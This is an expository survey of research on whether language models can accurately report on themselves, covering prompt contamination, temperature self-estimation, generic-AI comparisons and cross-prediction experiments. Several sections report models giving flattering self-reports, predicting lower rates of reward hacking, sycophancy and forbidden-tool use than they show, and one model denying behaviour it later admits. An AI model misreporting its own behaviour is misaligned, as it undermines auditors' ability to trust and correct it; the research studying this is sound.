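Once researchers have measured a behaviour, they can ask the model about it, but the context may already contain the answer. The researchers may have supplied it through a system prompt that names the model, a question that suggests a reply, or worked examples. The model may also have supplied it by writing text from which any reader could infer what the model is like.

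### Answers in the prompt

A system prompt can determine a model's preferences just by telling it which model it is. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) gave GPT-4o a list of pleasant and unpleasant words and asked it to write either "GPT" or "Claude" after each one. On the public website, 90% of its choices favoured GPT, pairing "GPT" with a pleasant word or "Claude" with an unpleasant one. Through the programming interface, where no system prompt told it which model it was, the figure was 51%, close to chance. Adding one line that called it ChatGPT raised the figure to 91%, while a line that called it Claude lowered it to 0.4%.

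Researchers can check whether naming the model in the prompt affects its self-reports by asking the same questions with its real name, with another model's name, and with no name. This triples the number of runs. Removing the system prompt can also mean testing something other than the product people use.

The wording of a question can supply an answer too. When Lehr and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash which version of Claude they were, both answered that they were Claude 2.0.

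Less obvious changes in wording also matter. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked five models the same questions about legal texts in several forms. When the question offered two options neutrally, Llama-3.1-8B chose the second in 479 of 3,394 English cases. It did so in 1,391 cases when the question asked yes or no about the first option, so that "no" meant the second. Braun concludes that models lean towards "no" in English, whatever it means. Llama's counts only partly fit this, because it chose the second option 2,004 times when the question began "Do you disagree" and "yes" meant that option. An answer to one wording is therefore weak evidence of what the model would say to another.

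### Examples from the wrong source

Worked examples are harder to remove because they are often part of the task. In *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models* (2026), a workshop paper, Konrad tested whether such examples can make a report differ from the state it is supposed to describe. The experiment used three openly available models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Konrad first added an activation pattern for joy, anger, fear or calm to each model while it answered questions such as "How do you feel right now?", and used these answers as the ground truth. The model then had to predict, with no pattern added, what it would have answered under one of the emotions.

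In the main condition, the prompt also contained four examples of questions and answers. The model had produced these answers under a different emotion, but the prompt did not mention this. If the question was about joy, for instance, the examples might come from anger. Konrad measured the effect as

source pull = S(report, answer under the wrong emotion) − S(report, answer under the right emotion)

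where S measures how many content words two texts share, from 0 to 1. A positive number means that the report was closer to the wrong emotion's answer.

| Examples in the prompt | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.025 | −0.022 | −0.012 |
| Four from the wrong emotion | +0.030 | +0.044 | +0.114 |
| The same four, answers blanked out | −0.014 | +0.002 | −0.042 |
| The same four, labelled with their real source | −0.001 | −0.017 | +0.004 |

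The wrong examples pulled all three models towards the wrong answers, and an honest label removed most of the effect. With eight examples, the pull rose to about 0.11 in Qwen and Gemma and 0.18 in Llama.

These shifts are small, since an answer the model actually gave under the right emotion scores between −0.75 and −0.96 on the same measure. By that comparison, the reports bore little resemblance to the right answers even without examples, so there was not much self-knowledge for the examples to override. The model was not in the emotional state when it made its prediction, and the prompt introduced each example answer as "My answer", which made copying reasonable. But the same copying would have looked like accurate self-report if the examples had come from the right emotion. Konrad therefore recommends changing the examples while keeping the question fixed, and treating accuracy as informative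 only if the reports stay the same.

### The sampling-temperature experiments

Sampling temperature shows how a model can learn about itself by reading its own output. The probabilities for the next piece of text come from scores that the model computes and software converts. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) gives the usual formula for a candidate v with score z_v at temperature T:

P(v) = exp(z_v/T) / Σ exp(z/T)

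The sum runs over all candidates. Suppose there are three, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The software picks the top candidate 87% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, 67% at 1 and 51% at 2. Lower temperatures therefore give more predictable text.

Whoever runs the model sets the temperature for each use, so the model cannot have learned the current value in training. The software applies the temperature after the model has scored the possible next words, so the setting can affect the model only through the words the software picks.

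Comșa and Shanahan first asked Gemini directly to estimate its temperature, and it usually denied having one. When they told it that it did, and set the temperature low, it answered "relatively low" and cited its recent responses, although the exchange they print contains no earlier responses. To give it some evidence, they then asked it to write a short sentence about elephants, discuss whether its temperature was high or low given that sentence, and end with HIGH or LOW, all in a single reply.

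Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini to write a sentence and judge, in the same reply, whether its temperature was high or low. They combined the two steps partly because, as they acknowledged, any model could take over another's conversation and carry on as if it had written it. At a temperature of 0.5, Gemini wrote that elephants are the largest land animals, called the sentence simple and factual, and answered LOW. At 1.5, it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered HIGH. Both answers were right, but they were only illustrations, and Comșa and Shanahan did not measure how often Gemini was right.

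Song and colleagues suspected that Gemini was judging how creative the sentence was. The original Gemini models were no longer available, so they tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They asked each model for a "factual" sentence, a "crazy" sentence or just a sentence, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures known mostly from the game World of Warcraft). They ran each of the nine prompts three times at every temperature from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, for a total of 567 replies per model.

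Every model almost always answered HIGH when the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence and LOW when it asked for a "factual" one, whatever the real temperature. The subject of the sentence had a smaller effect, with three of the four models answering HIGH more often for the fictional creatures than for elephants. So the prompt also suggested an answer, and often the wrong one.

Their second study tested whether a model has any advantage in judging itself. They took the sentences written at temperatures of 0.5 or below and 1.5 or above, and compared three kinds of judgement:

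- the writer's own verdict, given in the same reply as the sentence
- a verdict from the same model in a new conversation, given the sentence and told what kind of sentence the prompt had asked for
- a verdict from a different model with the same information

None was more accurate than guessing, and the writers did no better than the other models.

The text carries some trace of the sampling temperature. Mikhaylovskiy (2026), in *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models*, estimates it by finding the temperature at which a given language model would have been most likely to produce the text. An outsider who can run the model can do this without asking it anything. But a single short sentence provides little evidence for such an estimate, and the models in Song and colleagues' study appear to have relied on style instead.

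This is good evidence that the four models could not report their temperature in this task, but much weaker evidence about other internal states. Temperature acts only after the model has computed its scores, so a model could have good access to its activations and still fail to report its temperature.

### Controls and their costs

The basic precaution is to measure behaviour in one set of conversations and ask for self-reports in another, with a new conversation for each question. Atkinson and colleagues, following a design by Dillon Plunkett and colleagues, did this so that a model could not infer its preferences from choices it had just made. A long conversation can also change the answers by itself. In *Don't Ask* (2026), models rated their own states from 0 to 9 over ten turns. The ratings changed significantly between the first and last turn in 26 of 32 combinations of model and state,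 but they did not track the states that the researchers estimated from activations. Separate conversations require more runs and make it impossible to ask about something the model has just done, such as why it gave a particular answer.

Researchers who have changed a model's behaviour by fine-tuning should also ask the unmodified model the same questions. If it gives the same answers, the reports don't depend on the change. Atkinson and colleagues found that, before training on the invented characters' preferences, every model except the smallest gave reports that matched its own choices better than chance. They suggest that common sense guided both the choices and the reports. For example, a model might assume that a buyer wants a quiet washing machine, then choose and report accordingly. This control needs only one more set of runs, but researchers can't use it on a finished commercial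 model unless the developer has released an earlier version.

Researchers can catch answers that depend on a particular phrase by rewording the question, and a habit of choosing one end of a scale by reversing it. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a 300-item personality questionnaire, with each item in a new context. Some items point towards a trait such as neuroticism ("I worry about things") and others point away from it ("I keep my cool"). If F is a model's average answer to the items pointing towards the trait, R its average answer to the others, and m the midpoint of the scale, then:

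trait = m + (F − R)/2

bias = (F + R)/2 − m

A model that averages 4 out of 5 on both the regular and the reversed items gets a trait score of 3, the midpoint, and a bias of +1. Without the reversed items, its tendency to agree would look like neuroticism.

Among nearly 21,000 people, the correlation between F and R ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 depending on the trait, as one would expect if people were responding to the content. Among the models, it ranged from +0.61 to +0.81. Bias accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models, compared with 9–16% between people. Five models gave the same number for every item.

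Adding a reversed version of every question doubles the length of the test, and exact opposites are often hard to write. Reversed questions also don't correct for a model's tendency to describe itself favorably, since a model trained to sound calm will both deny that it worries and say that it stays calm.

The order of the answer options can also affect a model's answers. Five options can appear in 120 orders, and *Stance Drift* (2026) notes that trying every order is impractical. Random shuffling spreads the effect across runs, but it adds noise and so requires more runs. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) uses only two orders, presenting each scale once from high to low and once from low to high. This balances a preference for the first or last option, but not a preference for the middle of the list, because the middle options stay in the middle.

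A model that reasons in writing before it answers can read what it has written about itself, as Gemini did when it discussed its elephant sentence before judging its temperature. Researchers can prevent this by asking for a one-word answer or by scoring only the first word. Models usually comply. In Braun's study, 99.4% of the responses to yes-or-no questions contained only "yes" or "no". But a model may need to reason to use what it knows, so a failure under this restriction doesn't show that it lacks the knowledge. Some models also reason in writing anyway. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, asks models about changes to their activations before they have produced any other output. One of them, a version of DeepSeek-R1, began with reasoning that could use up its whole length limit, so its score may have reflected that reasoning rather than a final answer.

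If the model has to write something before it reports, researchers can show the same text to another model and ask it the same question. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) added patterns for states such as pain and fear to models' activations, then compared reports made with the state present with reports made from the text alone. Most reports mentioned nothing. The most common exception was Llama's answer "a non-emotional push" after the fear pattern, which it gave in 15 of 120 trials with the state present and 20 of 120 from the text alone. The answer is therefore no evidence that Llama detected the state. This check also helps when researchers write part of the model's earlier output themselves, because a reader may also notice that the planted words don't fit.

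A weak reader can miss clues to the answer in the text. Ferrara therefore proposes using three readers: a fresh copy of the same model, a stronger model, and a classifier trained on such texts. The model's report must beat the best of them. The classifier takes the most work because it needs many texts for which the right answer is known. Ferrara ran only the fresh copy, which was enough for a negative result because no model's reports beat it. A positive result would have required all three readers.

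### Letting a model read its own record

A model's self-reports can legitimately draw on its past output if the question is only how the model behaves. Lindsey gives the example of a model that notices strange replies it gave earlier in a conversation and realises that a user has tricked it into breaking its rules. Lindsey doesn't count this as introspection, but calls such abilities important and useful. Blandfort and Pawar similarly suggest that a system that can look up records of its own behaviour could describe itself accurately without any introspective mechanism.

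The record must come from the current version of the model, under the system prompt it will have. In a test of prediction, the record must also leave out the conditions the model has to predict, or the model can copy the answers. Blandfort and Pawar found that models predicted their own behaviour no better from their own history than from another model's. A developer who has the record may therefore get a more accurate answer by giving it to a different model, as happened with Claude Sonnet 4.

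## Comparing the report with answers about AI in general

A model can answer a question about itself from general knowledge about AI, even when the context contains nothing to copy. Researchers can't remove this knowledge from the weights, but they can find out how much of a self-report it would explain. They ask the same question about AI systems in general and check whether the self-reports fit the target model's behaviour better than the general answers do. If they don't, the comparison provides no evidence that the model used anything specific to itself.

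### The same question without "you"

Blandfort and Pawar made this comparison using several versions of the question, which give the model different amounts of information. In the version with the least, the model reads a description of a situation, such as a user disputing a correct exam answer, and estimates how many times out of 100 it would give way. In the version with the most, it reads the exact test questions one at a time, along with an explanation of how the test works, and predicts its own result on each. The average of these predictions is its predicted rate for the condition. In the generic-subject versions, the model gets the same information but makes predictions about "capable AI agents in general".

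Their original generic question differed from the self-report question in other ways too. It asked about 100 agents in one situation instead of 100 situations, and the description still addressed the model as "you". They therefore changed one feature at a time on the development set, and found no clear advantage to asking about "you" in any version. With the exact questions, the correlation with behaviour stayed between 0.32 and 0.38 whatever the wording. With only a description, changing "you" to AI in general in the final question raised the correlation from 0.11 to 0.19. When the description was also in the third person, the correlations were about the same (0.07 for "you", 0.06 for AI in general).

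### Predictions from outsiders

The target model itself answers the generic question, so researchers also need predictions from other sources. They can ask other models about themselves and use the average answer as a prediction about the target. They can also give the target's record to an outside analyst. In this study, the analyst was Claude Sonnet 4, which was told the target's name. The simplest method is to average other models' measured rates, which requires no questions.

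The table shows each prediction's average correlation with the target's behaviour on the test set. The two rows based on past rates cover eight of the nine evaluations.

| Information | Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The target, about itself | 0.04 |
| Description of the situation | The target, about AI in general | 0.16 |
| Description of the situation | Other models, about themselves | 0.10 |
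| The target's rates in other conditions | The target, about itself | 0.19 |
| The target's rates in other conditions | The outside analyst | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions | The target, about itself | 0.24 |
| The exact test questions | The target, about AI in general | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions | Other models, about themselves | 0.35 |
| None | Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

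More information made both self-reports and answers about AI in general more accurate. With the exact questions, the correlation for self-reports was on average 0.03 lower than for answers about AI in general in matched comparisons, with a 95% interval from 0.10 lower to 0.03 higher. Asking about "you" is therefore unlikely to have a large advantage.

The 0.35 for other models' answers is weaker evidence against self-knowledge than it seems, because it comes from averaging many models' answers, which cancels some of their individual errors. The 0.24 comes from one model at a time. The analyst comparison has a similar weakness, because Claude Sonnet 4 may be better at reading records than some of the targets. Blandfort and Pawar dealt with this by having each of the six smaller models read all six models' records, including its own. The predictions correlated with behaviour at 0.24 when a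 model read its own record and 0.25 when it read another's.

In the sycophancy evaluation, Llama-3.3-70B's self-report was 0 for every exam subject, so it can't help an auditor find the subjects where Llama gives way most often. When Llama saw the exact questions, its predictions correlated with its behaviour at 0.20. The other models' average rate of giving way correlated with Llama's behaviour at 0.37, because they tended to give way in some of the same subjects. With only a few dozen subjects, the difference between these correlations could easily be due to chance, so the evidence against self-knowledge has to come from the whole set of models and evaluations.

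### Why self-reports need not beat the average of other models

The 0.53 may mean that models know less about themselves than other models' behaviour reveals, but it doesn't show whether they have any self-knowledge. The average contains real measurements of everything the models have in common, and a model could know exactly how it differs from the others without knowing much about what they share.

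In reward hacking, for example, only about 0.10 of the reliable variation was specific to one model. A report that perfectly captured what made the model different, and nothing else, would correlate with the model's true rates at only √0.10, or 0.32. The average of other models reached 0.89.

Beating the average doesn't show self-knowledge either. On τ² policy, one of the airline evaluations, the average had a correlation of −0.09, so almost any sensible guess could do better. Blandfort and Pawar therefore use the average to separate shared behaviour from model-specific behaviour, not as a standard self-reports must meet.

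### Whose behaviour the answers fit

A more direct test is to compare each model's answers with every model's behaviour. For a model A,

self-advantage = r(A's answers, A's behaviour) − average of r(A's answers, B's behaviour)

where r is a correlation and the average runs over the other models B. A model with self-knowledge should have a positive self-advantage, while generic answers should fit everyone about equally well. Researchers need to average the result over many models, since some models are easier to predict than others.

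With the exact test questions, the answers correlated with the answering model's own behaviour at 0.27 and with other models' behaviour at 0.25, so the self-advantage was 0.02. On the development set, the self-advantage was much larger for two evaluations, at 0.21 on PropensityBench and 0.17 on capability, but on the test set these fell to −0.11 and 0.03.

This test also addresses a weakness in the generic question. A model asked what AI agents would do with a particular exam question may work out its own response and report that. Its generic answer would then contain self-knowledge too, which could make it as accurate as the self-report. But if models were doing this successfully, both sets of answers should fit their own behaviour noticeably better than other models' behaviour.

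On the development set, Blandfort and Pawar found some sign that a model's predictions can draw on information specific to that model without the model treating it as information about itself. They showed models the exact capability questions and asked each to predict a named model's score. The predictions correlated with the named model's behaviour at 0.41 when models predicted their own scores, and at 0.21 when they predicted another model's. But predictions about another model fit the predicting model's own behaviour (0.28) better than the other model's (0.21). Reading a question seems to have triggered some of the processing the model would use to answer it, and this affected the prediction whichever model it was about.

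Without the exact questions, naming the model made almost no difference. The correlation between predicted and actual capability scores averaged 0.16 when models predicted their own scores and 0.15 when they predicted other models' scores. For Llama-3.3-70B, the correlation was only 0.07 when it predicted its own scores, but 0.29 to 0.50 when the five other models predicted them.

### What self-reports add to the average

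Self-advantage could be small simply because the shared behaviour swamps the rest. A partial correlation reduces this problem by asking whether two sets of numbers still go together after accounting for a third. If x is the self-report, y is the behaviour and z is the average of other models,

r(x, y given z) = (r_xy − r_xz·r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

Suppose the self-reports correlate with behaviour at 0.4 and with the average at 0.5, and the average correlates with behaviour at 0.6. The partial correlation between the self-reports and behaviour, controlling for the average, is then (0.4 − 0.5 × 0.6) / √((1 − 0.5²)(1 − 0.6²)), or about 0.14. Most of the self-reports' apparent accuracy therefore came from what they shared with the average.

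In Blandfort and Pawar's data, the partial correlation was 0.04 for self-reports from a description, with an interval that includes zero, and 0.12 for self-reports from the exact questions, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.20. The correlation with the exact questions was positive in 52 of 87 combinations of model and evaluation, and most of it came from DiscrimEval and sycophancy.

The 0.12 is the most favourable result for self-knowledge among these tests, but it isn't sufficient evidence of it. The average comes from a small group of models with noisy measured rates, so it only roughly estimates how assistants behave in general. The test questions may show that the wrong option is unusually tempting in one subject. If the average misses this, a model that uses this information will predict more accurately than the average, but so would any other careful reader.

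To check for self-specific information, Blandfort and Pawar subtracted each model's answer about AI in general from its answer about itself. They then correlated this difference with the difference between the model's behaviour and the average of the other models. For example, if a model gave way unusually often in law and its self-reports reflected this, it should predict a higher rate in law for itself than for AI in general. The correlations in four versions of this test ranged from −0.03 to 0.05, and none was clearly different from zero.

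### The flattering shift

Models consistently gave more flattering answers when asked about "you" than when asked about AI in general. On the six evaluations that count harmful behaviour, models that had read only a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI in general, with an interval from 11 to 19 points. With the exact questions, the difference was 9 points. On capability, where a high score is good, models that had read only a description predicted scores 7 points higher for themselves. The answers differed little on DiscrimEval, where neither direction is flattering.

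A self-report that is more flattering than the answer about AI in general is not always less accurate. On reward hacking, self-reports from a description were 2 points too low on average, while answers about AI in general were 31 points too high. On PropensityBench, self-reports were 42 points too low and answers about AI in general were 35 points too low. Over all nine evaluations, self-reports were 19 points too low and answers about AI in general were 7 points too low.

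The individual answers suggest that the shift occurs because a model asked what "you" would do often states a policy, such as "I would not", and so predicts zero, but estimates a frequency when asked about AI in general. When models saw the exact questions, they predicted 0% for themselves but a higher figure for AI in general in 27% of cases, and the reverse in 3%. Describing the test more fully made this worse in some cases. One Gemini model's average prediction for itself fell from 75% to zero once the description described reward hacking as picking the wrong answer for points.

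Blandfort and Pawar added the comparison of levels after seeing the test results, so it is less secure than the findings they specified in advance. They suggest asking about AI in general when direct measurement is impossible, because the answers predict behaviour about as well as self-reports do and are less biased in the model's favour. An auditor cannot use these answers to detect that one model behaves differently from the others, although the self-reports in this study were hardly better for that purpose.

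### Larger models

The frontier models' self-reports were not clearly more accurate than those of smaller models. Blandfort and Pawar compared three frontier models with six small and medium-sized ones on the four evaluations where all of them varied enough to score. When the models reported from a description, the correlation was 0.02 higher for the frontier models, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.17. With the exact questions, the correlation was 0.36 for the frontier models and 0.32 for the smaller ones.

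The study therefore detected no improvement, but there may still be one. Blandfort and Pawar had planned to claim that frontier models had no meaningful advantage only if the upper end of the interval was below 0.05. It wasn't, so they withdrew the claim. Across the twelve model entries, accuracy on exam questions and accuracy of self-reports had a correlation of 0.48, which could be chance with so few entries but could also reflect a real trend. Even a real trend might not show self-knowledge, because the frontier models' predictions fit the smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own. One would expect this if the frontier models were mainly better at predicting how assistants in general behave.

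### What the results leave open

Given these results, the models' answers to broad questions about their behaviour are unlikely to openly express much information specific to each model. The evidence is strongest where models differ most and the test questions contain everything the model needs, but these conditions rarely occur together. The airline evaluations meet only the first, and capability meets only the second.

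Models could still have narrower self-knowledge, such as which considerations led them to a particular answer. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found some evidence of this. They had a model answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain its answer. A second model then predicted how the first would answer about a similar patient, with and without reading the explanation. They measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

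gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 84%, the gain is 20%, because it removes 4 of the 20 percentage points of error. Explanations helped for all 18 models, with gains of 11% to 37%. But any plausible explanation might help, so Mayne and colleagues replaced each one with an explanation from another family's model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the family, and the intervals for these differences were all above zero.

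The difference shows that the explanations contain something specific to the model. Mayne and colleagues interpret this as privileged self-knowledge, but it could be the model's view of heart disease. A model that treats age as a major risk will use age in its answers and mention it in its explanations, while another model may reach the same answer because of the patient's chest pain. The explanation would then help predict the model's answers even if the model had no knowledge of itself.

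Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, asked models another kind of narrow question, whether a given change to the prompt would change their answer. In one case, a misleading addition to a maths problem changed the answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten runs for GPT-5.5 and all ten for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both models had said that it would make no difference. If a model changes its answer in only 5% of cases, always predicting "no change" scores 95%, so Zeng and colleagues count only the improvement over a rule of this kind. Current models did somewhat better than such a rule, though Zeng and colleagues do not claim that this comes from privileged access. When they trained models on these questions, a model was not consistently better than others at predicting its own behaviour.

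Models might also know more than they are willing to report. Blandfort and Pawar tested this with a method from survey research, in which people say how many items on a list apply to them without saying which. They gave models lists with and without a sensitive behaviour and estimated its rate from the difference in counts. The estimates' correlation with behaviour averaged zero. The correlation was higher, at 0.22, when models were forced to choose which of two situations they were more likely to misbehave in, compared with 0.04 for direct self-reports from a description. But models could also make these choices using general knowledge about AI.

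In one case, a change of style seemed to draw out information that the model had not reported. Llama 4 Maverick flatly denied that it would ever use a forbidden tool until Blandfort and Pawar asked in slang and added that models do this all the time. Its answers then correlated with its behaviour at 0.47, and the result held when they repeated the test. The same prompt did not work on the other models they tried. They acknowledge that they can't fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting.

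### Ackerman's delegation game

If a model's verbal answers are biased, researchers can test whether it uses knowledge about itself without asking it to report that knowledge. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) tests for metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own internal states, with a method adapted from research on animals. Animals cannot describe their uncertainty, but they can skip a test when they are unsure.

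The model first answers a set of difficult questions, which shows which ones it gets right. It then plays a game with an invented teammate, starting with a record of how the teammate did on 50 other questions. The model gets new questions from the original set, one at a time, and either answers each one or passes it to the teammate, without ever having to say how confident it is. The team aims to get as many right as possible, so a model that can tell when it is unsure should pass those questions to the teammate.

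Ackerman tested 17 models on science and general-knowledge questions, each in multiple-choice and short-answer form. The main measure was the partial correlation between the model's decision and whether it had originally answered correctly, which was positive for many models but never above about 0.3. Ackerman also compared the decisions with the entropy of the original answer, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the options. Entropy is zero if the model puts everything on one option and highest if it gives all four an equal chance. It is a fairer measure of access than correctness, because a model can be confident and wrong. The partial correlation with entropy reached nearly 0.5 among the models for which these probabilities were available.

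A model could also decide whether to answer or pass by judging how hard each question looks. Ackerman therefore controlled for topic, length and similar features and, for many models, the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. These cues often predicted the decisions as well as or better than the model's own uncertainty did. Some cues were misleading, since several models passed more often on questions with numerical answers even though they did better than average on them.

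Ackerman also asked the same models how confident they were of getting each question right. In most cases, their stated confidence followed the surface cues more closely than their decisions in the game did, and followed entropy less closely. This suggests that the game can still detect some information that a model is able to use but a verbal question misses. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* adds some evidence that stated confidence and these decisions are connected, because training Llama-3.1-8B only on decisions to answer or delegate also improved how well its stated confidence matched its uncertainty.

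Several other explanations for success in the game remain:

- The choice to pass competes with the possible answers. If one answer is very probable, little probability is left for passing, even if nothing in the model monitors its confidence. In a version where the model only chose whether to answer, and answered later, the effect was smaller but generally still present.
- Companies may have trained models to know which kinds of question they are bad at. Ackerman thinks this can't be the whole explanation, because models from several companies succeeded, including on obscure facts that nobody is likely to have prepared them for.
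- Some questions may be hard for all language models in ways that the controls miss. A model could then pass on the right questions by using generic knowledge about what AI finds difficult.

The last problem requires the same comparison as self-reports do. Ackerman measured whether a model's decisions matched its own uncertainty, but not whether they matched it better than they matched other models' uncertainty. Without that comparison, the game shows that models can act on some signal of difficulty, but not how much of that signal is specific to each model.

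Even the models that had such a signal made little use of it. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better with its teammate than the stronger of the two would have done alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another. Some models, especially OpenAI's, rarely delegated even when the teammate had a perfect record. A low score in the game can therefore reflect a reluctance to delegate, just as a model can report a low rate of misbehaviour because it is reluctant to admit it.

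## Comparing the model with another model trained to predict it

The outsiders in the last section had at most a short record of the target model's behaviour. If the target predicts its own behaviour better than they do, it may only have had more information of a kind that an outsider could also be given. Binder and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the outsider, a second model, on thousands of facts about how the target behaves, then tested whether the target still predicted itself better. The second model's predictions are called cross-predictions.

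### Binder and colleagues' experiment

The procedure has five steps:

1. Give the target a short task, such as completing the phrase "Near the summits of Mount", and record its answer.
2. In a new conversation, ask the target to suppose that it had received this task, and to name one property of the answer it would give, such as the second character. If it would write "Fuji", the right reply is "u". The model has to reply at once, without reasoning in writing.
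3. Fine-tune the target on about 30,000 such questions with the right replies. The result is the self-trained model.
4. Fine-tune a different model on the same number and mix of questions, with replies that describe the self-trained model's behaviour.
5. Ask both models about kinds of task that were not in the training data, and score them against what the self-trained model does.

The questions ask about a property because a model asked for its whole answer could ignore the hypothetical wording and do the task. Other properties included whether a number would be odd or even, whether the answer would start with a vowel, and whether the model would pick the more wealth-seeking of two options. Training used six datasets, including Wikipedia sentences and lists of countries, and testing used six others, including lists of animals and exam questions. The properties stayed the same, so the models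 had practised naming the second character of an answer, for example, but not on the test datasets.

Step 4 uses replies from the self-trained model because fine-tuning slightly changes a model's behaviour. The second model is therefore trained on the behaviour it will have to predict, which if anything gives it a small advantage.

As in Zeng and colleagues' study, a prediction also has to beat the rule of always guessing the commonest answer. Before training, the models did little better than this rule. Afterwards, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o each predicted themselves much better than the other model could:

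| Model making the predictions | Accuracy on Llama 70B | Accuracy on GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

The experiment needs each model to predict both itself and the other, because a comparison on only one target could reflect skill. If GPT-4o predicts itself better than Llama predicts it, GPT-4o may just be better at this sort of question. Suppose each score is the sum of how easy the target is to predict, how skilled the predictor is, and a bonus when the two are the same model. Subtracting the other model's score from the target's score at predicting itself removes the first part. For Llama as the target, the difference is 16.7 points, which is the bonus plus any lead Llama has in skill. For GPT-4o, it is 12.8 points, which is the bonus minus that lead. Averaging the two differences cancels the lead and gives a bonus of about 15 points.

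The effect was not universal. GPT-3.5 predicted itself only 0.8 points better than the second model did.

More training examples of the same kind would probably not have closed the gap in accuracy between the other model and the target itself. Binder and colleagues varied the number of examples about Llama that they gave GPT-4o, and its accuracy levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000. With GPT-4 as the target, accuracy levelled off at 36.2%, while GPT-4 predicted itself with 49.6% accuracy.

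Their other evidence is about calibration, or whether a model's predictions have the right probabilities. Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. A calibrated prediction of the second character would be "a" 70% of the time and "e" 30%. On a task like this, Llama's average error fell from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points after training on its own behaviour, but only to 21.3 after cross-prediction training. The training examples contained only the most likely answer, so Llama did not learn the other probabilities from them. But for two of the four properties they examined in Llama, the self-trained model had no clear advantage in calibration.

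### Self-simulation

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models succeed by self-simulation. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each working on the previous one's output. On this account, earlier layers compute what the model would write ("Fuji") and later ones extract the property ("u") before the model writes anything. Another model using this method would compute its own answer to the task, and would then have to correct for its differences from the target model.

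Self-simulation would explain why the advantage depends so much on the length of the answer. A model might be able to compute one word internally, but is unlikely to compute a whole film review. Most models did no better than guessing the most common answer when they had to predict whether a review they wrote would be positive, what they would call a story's main character, or how long a response would be. Self-simulation would also explain GPT-3.5's weak result if that model is worse at doing two steps of reasoning internally. But the experiment did not measure the models' internal computations, so self-simulation remains a hypothesis.

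If this explanation is right, a model may not need to represent anything as a fact about itself. It could work out its answer in the usual way and report the answer's second letter. Blandfort and Pawar's models seem to have done something similar when their predictions about another model fitted their own behaviour better than that model's.

In another test, Binder and colleagues trained Llama and GPT-4o to predict whether Llama would change its answer if a user replied "Are you sure?". An auditor would want to know about this behaviour more than about the second letter of a word. Both models learned to predict Llama's behaviour, but Llama had no advantage. It was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%, against 50% for guessing. GPT-4o could learn from the same examples whatever the training taught Llama about its own sycophancy.

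Training on short answers did not give the models broader self-knowledge either. On tests of a model's knowledge of itself and its situation, GPT-4o trained to predict its own answers scored 0.48, compared with 0.49 for a version trained on similar tasks without self-prediction. It improved markedly only at predicting its own next words, a task close to the one it was trained on.

### The similarity objection

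Llama and GPT-4o come from different companies and learned from different data. A model may predict itself best simply because it resembles itself more than any other model does. If a close relative of Llama could predict Llama just as well, similar models would share the advantage, and it would not require special access to oneself. Training the other model on Llama's behaviour reduces this problem but may not remove it, because two models can generalise differently from the same examples.

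Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested this on 21 openly available models with between 1.5 and 405 billion weights. (Song, Mahowald and Hu also worked on the paper with the thermometer example.) They measured each model's preferences between two sentences, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps", in two ways:

- The direct preference is log P(first sentence) − log P(second sentence), where P is the probability the model assigns to the sentence.
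- The stated preference comes from a prompt that asks which sentence is better English, with "1" or "2" as the answer. It is the difference between the log probabilities of the two answers, averaged over both orders of the sentences.

They then correlated every model's stated preferences with every model's direct preferences. They measured how similar two models are by correlating the models' direct preferences. They also sorted pairs by how closely the models were related. The closest relatives were versions of one model that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and other random parts of training. The next closest were a model before and after it was fine-tuned as an assistant, followed by other members of the same family and then unrelated models.

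In simplified form, the test is a regression over all pairs of models A and B:

r(A's stated preferences, B's direct preferences) = b₀ + b₁ × similarity(A, B) + b₂ × [A = B]

The last term is 1 if A and B are the same model and 0 otherwise. If models have privileged access, b₂ should be positive, because a model's statements should fit its own probabilities better than similarity predicts.

On the 294 sentence pairs where the models disagreed at least slightly, the researchers found that a model's statements fitted its own probabilities no better than those of its close relatives. The fit to unrelated models' probabilities was only 0.03 worse. After the researchers controlled for similarity between models, a model's statements fitted its own probabilities slightly less well than expected. A second experiment, which asked which of two words better continued a text, gave the same result. Its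 texts were Wikipedia, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random strings of words. Both results held when the researchers included only the largest models.

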